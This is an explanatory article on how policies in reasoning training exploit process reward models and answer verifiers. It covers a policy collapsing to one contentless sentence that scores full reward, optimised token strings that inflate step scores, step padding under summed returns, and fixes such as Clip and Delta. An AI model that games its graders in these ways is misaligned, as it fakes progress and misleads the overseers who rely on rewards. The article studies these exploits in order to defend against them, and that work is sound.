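# Exploits of Process Reward Models and Automated Answer Verifiers in Reasoning Training

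## How step graders and answer verifiers turn text into reward

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a written solution. Developers can use its scores as the reward when training another model to reason. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on competition mathematics. It ended up answering every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", and the PRM gave that line the full reward of 1.0.

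The line contains neither mistakes nor mathematics. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was small (about 1.5 billion parameters) and had solved almost none of these problems before training, so its accuracy could not fall much. It finished at 0%. But the reward reached its maximum within the first 100 training steps, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run had succeeded.

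This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses to a problem, and an automatic grader gives each response a numerical score, the reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make text like the high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that most open reasoning models are now trained this way. They attribute the method's appeal to a reward that takes little compute and no human annotators, and to a widespread assumption that a policy would find it hard to game.

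Reward hacking usually means that the measured reward rises without any improvement at the intended task. Despite the name, it doesn't require the model to plan anything, because the training update uses the grader's score in the same way whether or not that score is correct.

### One problem, four responses

Tiwari and colleagues use this problem as an illustration. Jeff's work is 3 miles away, and he walks there and back five times a week. How many miles does he walk? The reference answer (the stored correct answer) is 30. Suppose the policy writes these four responses.

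| Response | Answer verifier | Step grader that looks for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day; 6 × 5 = 30 | accepts | no error |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | rejects | error in step 1 |
| 5 miles a day for 6 days; 5 × 6 = 30 | accepts | error in step 1 |
| "Let's work through this carefully." | rejects | no error |

An answer verifier checks only the final answer, so it accepts the third response, in which a made-up distance and a made-up working week happen to multiply to 30. A step grader catches the made-up values. But it finds no error in the fourth response, which is what this literature calls a reasoning opener, a phrase that announces reasoning but contains none.

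A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. Whether the third response counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was a correct final answer, accepting it was the right result. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim was valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is also a false positive.

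The false positives that matter most for training are the exploitable ones, which are triggered by a feature of the response that the policy can learn to produce, such as a stock phrase or a stray symbol. The policy can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

### Rules, tests and models as verifiers

A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program that pulls the final answer out of the response, tidies the notation and compares the result with the reference answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) required the policy to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that the verifier could find it easily.

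Rule-based verifiers very rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used verifiers on answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 1% of the responses they accepted were wrong, but they rejected 14% of correct responses on average. A verifier may reject a correct answer because it has no rule that equates 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 0.5π with 90°. On a set of general science questions, where answers vary more in form, one of the verifiers recognised only 47% of the correct responses.

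Execution-based verifiers run the response. A program must pass a suite of tests, and a formal proof must pass a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which software can check every inference. The verdict is only as good as the tests or the formal statement that the proof establishes.

A model-based verifier uses a language model, often called an LLM judge, to decide whether to accept a response. The model usually sees the reference answer too. Generative verifiers write text, often a chain of reasoning, before the verdict, while discriminative ones give the verdict directly. A hybrid verifier applies rules first and sends only the responses they reject to a model. The model can then accept correct answers that the rules rejected because of odd notation, but it can also accept wrong ones. Because it never reviews the responses that the rules accepted, a hybrid always accepts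 at least as much as its rules would alone.

### Where step scores come from

Checking a final answer requires one stored answer per problem, while training a PRM requires solutions with a label on every step. Developers have mostly gotten these labels from one of two sources.

Human labellers are one source of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The training signal stopped at the first incorrect step. This limited the work of labelling, because deciding whether a solution is correct without an answer key already amounts to looking for its first mistake. The researchers favoured solutions that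 their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

The other source is sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) did away with the human labellers and built its step labels automatically. A "completer" model takes the solution up to step *t* and continues it to the end several times over, and the label is the share of continuations that arrive at the reference answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as

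$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations from step } t}{\text{number of all continuations sampled from step } t}$$

and cuts the cost with a binary search. Sample from the middle step; if no continuation succeeds, the first error very probably lies in the first half, and if some do, the search moves on to the second. *MM-PRM* (2025) puts the underlying idea plainly: a step counts as reliable if continuations from it often lead to the right answer. People and sampled continuations were still the main sources of step labels in October 2026, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which proposes labels with a basis in Lean instead.

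A human label records whether the solution contains an error so far, while a sampled label records how likely the completer is to succeed from that point. The sampled label therefore depends on the completer and the difficulty of the problem as well as on the step. Suppose a solution to Jeff's problem begins "3 + 3 = 5 miles a day". If the completer corrects this error in three continuations out of ten, the wrong step gets a label of 0.3. A correct first step on an olympiad problem might get only 0.1 because the completer rarely solves the problem.

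Developers also have to combine the step scores into one reward, and the sensible method depends on what the PRM is trained to predict. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, which gives the probability that all of them were. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for one open PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, because it estimates the chance of success at each step, and the lowest step score for another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because it locates the first error.

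The Qwen PRM gave the opener 1.0, which is defensible because the line has no error in it. An estimate of success might not have done better. On a problem as easy as Jeff's, a competent completer that starts from "Let's work through this carefully." will nearly always reach 30, so the sampled label for that line would be close to 1. Both kinds of score describe text that could still continue, so a policy that stops after its opener gets the score of a good beginning. For a one-step response, the product, the minimum and the last score are all the same number, so none of them penalises the policy for stopping there.

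### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Most of the experiments on reward hacking in reasoning training use the same update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of *G* responses to the same problem and measures each against the rest:

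$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of response *i* and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage. The policy update then maximises, on average over the group,

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The clipping limits how much the objective can gain from a large change in that ratio. The last term, a KL penalty with weight *β*, charges the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

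Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts, all wrong, and the verifier rejects them. The eighth is empty, and the verifier accepts it. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the population standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The empty response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The update therefore makes empty responses more likely and penalizes all seven attempts equally, including any that went wrong only in the last line.

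As the exploit spreads through the group, the numbers change as follows.

| Empty responses among the eight | Advantage of each empty response | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none left) |

With seven empty responses, the one remaining attempt has the largest advantage in magnitude. With eight, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice programmers add a small constant to the denominator.) The reward then stops pushing the policy towards the exploit, but does not push it away either. If one of the eight responses were a correct solution, the verifier would accept it too, and every advantage would still be zero.

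Only the KL penalty remains, if there is one. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and uses a variant of GRPO that discards any group in which the verifier accepts every response or rejects every response. This is sensible in ordinary training, since such groups carry no signal, but after an exploit has taken over, it discards every group. DeepSeek-AI kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. If an exploit had taken hold in such a run, the next replacement would have copied it into the reference.

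Step scores fit into the same scheme. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that normalises each step's score using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores across all responses. The advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) is then the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end of the response.

### Accuracy on stored solutions and behaviour in training

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of solutions. The resulting score depends on both the grader and that set, and training changes the solutions the grader has to judge.

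A verifier's false-positive rate on stored responses can differ greatly from its rate on the responses of a policy trained against it. In a hypothetical case, a verifier judges 10,000 stored responses, 5,000 of them wrong, and its only error is accepting one empty response. Its false-positive rate is 0.02%, which most people would call excellent. If a policy trained against it then drifts into writing only empty responses, the rate rises to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

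Rarity offers little protection because training runs are large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. A response that the untrained policy writes once in a million attempts would be expected to appear about five times in such a run, and each time the verifier accepts it, the update makes it slightly more likely. By comparison, Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their verifiers on 8,000 responses, a respectable number for such a test.

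The early evidence for PRMs came from a milder test than training. Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and let the PRM pick the best. Its pick was right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On newer exam questions, with 100 candidates for each, it was right on 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Picking the top scorer favours solutions that the grader overrates, but the PRM held up well, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model writing the solutions never changed in response to the scores. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a policy that adapts to the grader.

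*DeepSeekMath* suggested in early 2024 that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise a policy that had changed since the reward model was trained. It tried retraining the reward model during the run on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% older data mixed in. Even when no policy is training against a verifier, it can miss more errors when the responses come from a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. They add that for verifiers with a reference answer, a decline of this sort during training is still mostly a hypothesis.

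The practical safeguard is an oracle reward, a more trusted score that researchers compute alongside the training reward to see whether the two diverge. Huang and colleagues, for instance, sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, grade the policy's answers. If the training reward rises and the oracle reward does not, the policy has probably found a false positive. But the oracle can also be wrong. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy's outputs eventually fooled the stronger judge used to check the weaker one.

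### Why DeepSeek-R1 relied on rules

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and its design choices shaped much of the work that followed. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards. One reward depended on checking the final answer or running test cases, and another, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Training with these rewards raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

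The company kept neural reward models out of reasoning training, whether they scored steps or whole answers, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale runs. Retraining the reward models to keep up also takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek-AI had further objections to PRMs in particular. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. DeepSeek-AI also wrote that a PRM that is itself a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". "Inevitably" is a strong word for a lesson drawn from the company's own unsuccessful attempts, and the company added that such failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It still rated PRMs as good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which fits what Lightman and colleagues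 had found.

DeepSeek-AI did use learned rewards to make the final model helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. A later revision of the report also lists an LLM judge with a reference answer among the methods that are robust against hacking, at least where answers are short and well defined. That claim has held up less well than the warning about PRMs, because researchers have since found judges of this kind that accept empty responses. Model-based verifiers have nonetheless spread to medicine, general science and open-ended writing, where rules reject too many good answers or nobody can write adequate rules.

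## Three tests of open process reward models

DeepSeek-AI's warning about PRMs came from training runs that outsiders can't inspect. Other developers have released PRMs publicly, and Tiwari and colleagues put three of them through increasingly harsh tests. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They first edited solutions and measured how the scores changed, then searched for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Finally, they trained a policy on PRM scores alone, the experiment that ended in one contentless sentence.

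These PRMs are closely related. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), written by the Qwen PRM's developers, lists Skywork's PRMs as derivatives of Qwen2.5-Math, and the Qwen PRM belongs to the same family. The policy in the training test was also a Qwen2.5 model. The results may not carry over to PRMs from other model families.

The reward was the score of the last step for the Skywork PRMs and the lowest step score for Qwen. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 would get a reward of 0.7 from Skywork and 0.2 from Qwen.

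Each step score depends on the question and all the text up to that step, so the last score can reflect an early error, but it may not. If the reward is the minimum step score, a low score at any step limits the reward, whatever text follows.

### Editing the solutions

For the first test, Tiwari and colleagues started from ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions in which people have marked the errors. They had GPT-4o edit the material in eight ways and recorded how much the reward changed. The before-and-after pairs make up PRM-BiasBench, which they had introduced in an earlier paper as part of a testing framework named PRMProbe.

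Four of the edits change only the wording. For example, a step that computes "the sum of the first three terms" becomes one that adds "the initial three numbers together", while the calculation 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 stays the same. A good PRM's reward should not change after these edits. The other four damage the reasoning or its connection to the question, so the reward should drop sharply. One of them changes the question so that Jeff's workplace is 8 miles away instead of 3 and he walks there seven times a week, but the solution still calculates with 3 and 5. The mean changes in reward for the two 7B models were as follows.

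| Edit | What changes | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Different words for the same step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | Redundant explanation inside a step | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | The same step in fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering | Clauses within a step change places | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Shuffled question | The solution appears under an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
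| Changed numbers | The question gets new numbers, the solution keeps the old ones | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Hallucination | A step gains an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removed question | The solution appears with no question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs barely react to wording. Both react most to changed numbers, and Skywork's reactions to the other three corruptions are weak.

Tiwari and colleagues' description of the results does not fit these averages well. They write that Skywork reliably penalises shuffled questions, with most changes clustered around −0.8, and that Qwen largely misses them. But Qwen's scores fell more on average than Skywork's. The Skywork figures are especially hard to reconcile with the description, because with a mean change of −0.20 and the reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of the changes can be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the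 distribution. Qwen's average of −0.32 is easier to reconcile, since many scores could have stayed the same while a minority fell sharply.

The descriptions and averages also conflict for hallucinations. In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues report that Qwen's changes had two clusters, one at −1 and another near zero, and in an appendix they write that Qwen "misses hallucinations". The clusters fit a mean of −0.78 if roughly four in five corrupted solutions lost nearly all of their score, but then Qwen would be fairly good at catching hallucinations, and much better than Skywork. Either the averages or the descriptions must contain a mistake, so claims about which PRM misses which corruption deserve little weight. The contrast between wording and changed numbers is safer, because the descriptions and the averages agree on it.

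Even the averages need care, because it isn't obvious that every corrupting edit should lower the score. Tiwari and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a remainder problem in which the edit adds to one step the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. A PRM designed to detect errors should give that step a lower score. But Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, which an unused assumption may not reduce by much. Removing the question leaves the solution unchanged, so a small change in score there isn't clearly a failure either.

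The averages also come without the solutions' original scores. A solution that already scores close to 0 can barely fall when GPT-4o corrupts it, and it will probably stay near 0 when GPT-4o rephrases it. ProcessBench contains many flawed solutions, so low original scores may explain some of the apparent insensitivity to both rewording and corruption.

The checking procedure could also have made the PRMs look slightly steadier than they are. GPT-4o first confirmed that each edit worked as intended, and the researchers then inspected by hand the pairs whose reward had changed by more than 0.5. This second check could catch a bad rephrasing only if it had moved the score by that much.

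Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have largely overcome the preference for long answers documented in reward models for whole responses. A later experiment suggests a limit to this conclusion. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted entire redundant steps, such as restatements and repeated checks, without changing the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions.

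The two findings can both be right, since the longer wording in PRM-BiasBench stays inside existing steps. The method of combining scores also matters. Shihab and colleagues show that if a PRM's reward is the average of *k* step scores with mean *r̄*, then inserting *m* steps with mean *r̄*<sub>ins</sub> changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

If the original steps keep their scores, adding five restatements that score 0.9 each to five steps that average 0.6 would raise the average to 0.75. An extra step can't raise the minimum unless it also changes the scores of the steps that follow. The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.010 to 0.012 counts. Shihab and colleagues had planted an error in half of their original solutions, so such low scores may have been common.

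### Searching for tokens that raise the score

Edits of this kind show how a PRM reacts to changes chosen in advance. In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to look for weaknesses. They took eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and searched for a single string of tokens that would raise the reward of all eight.

The search requires access to the PRM's weights. It keeps, for each position in the string, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then calculates how the reward would respond to a small shift in those probabilities and shifts them in the direction that helps. The quantity to maximise is

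$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\ \tau \oplus e)\ -\ \lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

where *R* is the PRM's reward, *B* is the batch of questions *q* with flawed solutions *τ*, *e* is the added string, *⊕* stands for adding it to the solution, and *Ω* is the entropy of the probabilities. Entropy is high while a position is still spread over many tokens and zero once it has settled on one. The weight *λ* grew a thousandfold over 1,000 rounds, so the search explored at first and then had to commit to real tokens.

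For the Skywork PRMs, the researchers put the string after the solution, where it could influence the last score. A string there could not raise the minimum score, which was the target for Qwen, so for Qwen they put it between the question and the solution. They then tested each string on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used.

| PRM | AIME 2024, no string | AIME 2024, 100 tokens | AIME 2025, no string | AIME 2025, 100 tokens |
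|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

In the attack on the smallest PRM, the string quadrupled the reward on the solutions used in the search and tripled it on the new ones, although the mathematics before it had not changed. A 50-token string was enough to raise the reward to 0.576 on the first set and 0.529 on the second. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues also measured the region around each string in which the reward stayed high. For 100-token strings, this region was 2.2 times as large as the region around a random string, so an approximate copy of the string might also work.

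The best string for the 7B Skywork PRM had 50 tokens and raised the reward by only about 0.07 on each set. The search failed on the Qwen PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues write "resists optimization entirely". They take this as a sign that larger models offer some protection.

That claim is too strong for sets of only eight solutions. Without any string, the Qwen PRM scored 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The 0.658 is also surprisingly high, because the solutions were all flawed and a PRM that locates first errors should have scored them close to 0.

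The Qwen search also finished 0.22 below the reward that the solutions had with no string added. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that no good string exists, and a better search might find one. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that raising the score of one step lowered the scores of others. Taking the minimum step score as the reward also makes the search harder, because only the lowest-scoring step supplies a gradient at any moment, which gives the optimiser very little information.

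The failed search should give little reassurance, because in the training experiment a policy with no access to the weights found text that scored 1.0 on the same Qwen PRM. The policy's task was easier in one respect, since it could leave the solution out, while the string had to raise the score of a flawed solution.

### Training a policy on the reward alone

In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems. The only reward came from a PRM, the 1.5B Skywork PRM in one run and the Qwen PRM in the other. They also tracked final-answer accuracy as an oracle reward.

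With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Tiwari and colleagues report rewards above 0.9 in their abstract, which matches the Qwen run better. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, or roughly one of the thirty problems in a year's competition. The policy still wrote elaborate mathematical solutions, but they were wrong.

Such a policy might have learned to reason somewhat better without getting as far as correct answers, or it might have learned a style that the PRM favours. To separate the two, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. If the reward came from the reasoning, new wording should make no difference. The untrained policy's solutions had a mean reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's had 0.641. After rephrasing, the latter fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

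$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. The experiment is clever and needs few resources, but neither label is fully justified.

The researchers did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions as a control, so it is unknown how much reward those would have lost. In the first test, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If it lowers the reward by that much here regardless of any learned style, the share attributed to style falls to 0.149 / 0.395, or about 38%. Rambling, mistaken solutions are also harder to rephrase faithfully than tidy ones, and any mathematics lost in rephrasing would count as style.

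The error could also run in the other direction. Rephrasing changes words and syntax but keeps most of the layout, including the number of steps and the presence of a confident conclusion, and a policy can learn all of these without learning any mathematics. The 57% that survived GPT-4o's rephrasing therefore should not be read as better reasoning, particularly since accuracy had hardly moved.

Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by 0.02 and those of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169, about eight times as much. The comparison is rough because the PRMs in the two tests differed in size, but it suggests that style can seem to have little effect on a PRM's scores for stored solutions, yet have a large effect once a policy has trained long enough to find a style that the PRM scores highly.

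The Qwen run failed in a different way, ending in the same contentless opener for every problem. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) criticise existing PRMs for judging steps in isolation or failing to tie step scores to the final result, and this run is an extreme case of both problems. Taking the minimum did not help either, although *Stop Summation* recommends a form of minimum as a defence against reward hacking.

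The low accuracy may partly reflect the policy, which was very weak for problems of this difficulty and might not have learned much even with a perfect grader. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one. In the other groups, a verifier that checks final answers would reject every response, and every advantage would be zero. Tiwari and colleagues did not train the same policy with such a verifier, or on easier problems, so their runs can't show that PRM rewards prevented the policy from learning.

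The weak policy also makes it hard to distinguish a plateau, in which true performance stops improving while reward rises, from a collapse, in which true performance falls. The Skywork run looks like a plateau and the Qwen run like a collapse, but true performance in both started so close to zero that the difference hardly matters.

For Skywork, however, the low accuracy does count against the PRM no matter how weak the policy was, because the PRM's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success. The mean score was above 0.8 while accuracy was at most 4%, an overestimate by a factor of at least twenty. A good estimator would have kept its scores near zero throughout.

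### How far the fluency explanation goes

In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues write that current graders "act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". Taken literally, this conflicts with their first test, in which changing the numbers in a question produced the largest score drop in both PRMs even though the solution remained exactly as fluent. The Qwen collapse doesn't support the claim either, because a flawless error-finder would also find nothing wrong with the opener.

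*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers a better description: the models' scores seem to depend on whether the parts of the input agree with each other. The researchers altered the input to both Skywork PRMs and two reward models based on Llama 3.1, and measured how far the scores moved. Removing the question had the smallest effect, probably because it left nothing for the solution to disagree with. Replacing it with another question had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers in the original question had the largest, especially on simple word problems.

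The pattern also appeared when Xu and colleagues used the scores to choose among several solutions. Without a reward model, a 7B mathematics policy averaged 64.4% over four benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with the 7B Skywork PRM raised the average to 67.4%, and hiding the question from the PRM lowered it only to 67.2%. Showing the PRM the wrong question removed nearly all of the gain. For a small Llama policy with a Llama-based PRM, choosing among eight solutions under the wrong question gave about 23%, compared with 24.8% without selection.

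A grader that checks consistency is more useful than one that checks fluency, but it can miss an error if the rest of the solution is consistent with it. Unfounded assumptions don't contradict the other steps, which may be why Skywork's PRM accepted so many of them.

The evidence for surface features is better where the text is unlike what the PRM was built to grade. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used the Qwen PRM to steer seven policies. At each step the policy proposed five continuations, and the one with the highest score went into the solution. The steering helped ordinary mathematics models, and raised Mathstral-7B from 40% to about 55% on one benchmark. It mostly hurt reasoning models, which write long deliberations before they answer. Qwen3-8B fell from 34% to about 30% on another benchmark. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was the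 one large exception, rising from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad problems, so the failure was less consistent than the researchers' summary suggests.

Dontsov and colleagues then fitted linear formulas to predict the PRM's final score from the activity in each of its 28 layers. The early layers predicted almost nothing for ordinary solutions, but for reasoning models' text, the second layer accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the score. Early layers have done little processing, so this suggests that the score correlates with a shallow feature of the text.

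Their most quoted figure, that 80% of "these features" respond to whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, is weaker evidence. The researchers broke the activity in a middle layer into 32,768 features, then selected 50 that were far more active on reasoning models' text than on ordinary solutions. The 80% is 40 of those 50, not a share of all 32,768. Since the two kinds of text differ visibly in format, we should expect features chosen this way to respond to formatting. The researchers also did not switch the features off to see whether the score changed.

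Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, did intervene on features. Their starting point was examples such as a step that required *x* to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, and which the PRM scored at 0.973. Their explanation is that some stylistic feature *Z* influences both how a solution *X* reads and what label *Y* the annotators gave it. A PRM trained on such labels learns to reward the style along with the logic. The standard correction is to score the solution under each possible value of the feature and average the results according to how common each value is:

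$$E[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z = z]\,P(Z = z)$$

They found candidates for *Z* by comparing high-scoring wrong steps with all other steps and keeping the features whose activity differed most. They then applied the correction inside the PRM while it guided a search through possible solutions. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on harder competition problems and from 77.9% to 79.5% on school problems. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

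So surface features do have some causal influence on the score, but the correction lowered the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average. A drop of that size would take the impossible inequality's score from 0.973 to roughly 0.93. Song and colleagues' derivation assumes that the style feature almost determines the label, and an effect of 0.04 seems too small to fit that assumption. They may have found only some of the relevant features, or most of these errors may have another cause, such as the PRM being unable to do the mathematics. Their policies were also fixed, so the result doesn't show how large the effect becomes when a policy trains against the score.

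The training labels may partly explain this. Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, points out that even wrong solutions contain mostly correct steps. If labelling stops at the first mistake, a solution that goes wrong at step 8 contributes seven positive labels and one negative. A PRM trained on such data can do well by rating plausible steps as correct. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set of solutions with errors in individual steps, found this bias towards positive scores in many open PRMs, some of which did worse than random guessing.

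Tiwari and colleagues recommend several repairs, including training PRMs on corrupted solutions and combining step scores with a check of the final answer, but tested none of them. The answer check would have stopped the Qwen run from ending as it did, because the opener contains no answer. It would have helped less in the Skywork run, where nearly all of the policy's answers were wrong. The check would have rejected almost all of them, and the PRM's step scores would still have determined which wrong solutions training reinforced.

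## What models learn when step scores are added up

Tiwari and colleagues rewarded each response with the score of a single step, either the last or the lowest. Standard reinforcement learning adds scores up instead. It credits an action with the return, the sum of all rewards from that point on:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the PRM's score for step *i*. The discount factor *γ* can make later steps count for less, but for language models it is often 1. Adding scores makes sense in a game where points are the goal, but in a written solution the policy controls the number of steps, and every extra step with a positive score raises the return.

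Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy could add five harmless restatements that score 0.9 each, or replace the solution with a single opening sentence that scores 0.95.

| Rule | Three-step solution | With five restatements | Opening sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 6.9 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

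The sum gives the padded solution nearly three times the reward of the plain solution, though the padding adds no mathematics. The minimum removes the gain from padding and the product penalizes padding, but both give their highest reward to the empty opening. None of the four rules ranks the plain solution first.

### Padding, Clip and Delta

Padding had appeared in training by October 2024. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with Proximal Policy Optimization, GRPO's predecessor. The policy received 5 points for a correct answer, plus the PRM's score of at most 1 for each step. Six restatements scored at 0.9 each would therefore add 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

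One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy wrote "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Establish formula.", which the PRM scored at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these only 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score raises the return. The return reached 146.42, so the response must have had well over a hundred steps.

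Before training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH, a set of competition math problems. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues tested two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold *η* from each step score *s<sub>k</sub>* and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

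A good step then adds nothing to the total and a bad one lowers it, so padding can't raise the score. With a threshold of 0.85, the solution in the example gets −0.05 − 0.15 + 0 = −0.20 with or without the restatements. The opening sentence alone still scores higher, at 0, and only the points for a correct answer can outweigh that advantage.

Delta pays for the difference between neighbouring scores. For a solution with *K* steps,

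$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets a reward of 0 because the answer check already covers it. In the total, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only *s*<sub>1</sub> remains. The example solution gets 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.8, and the padded version also gets 0.8. By the same cancellation, the return from step *k* onwards is *s<sub>k</sub>*. The policy can still increase its reward by writing bland steps that the PRM rates highly, but no longer by writing more of them.

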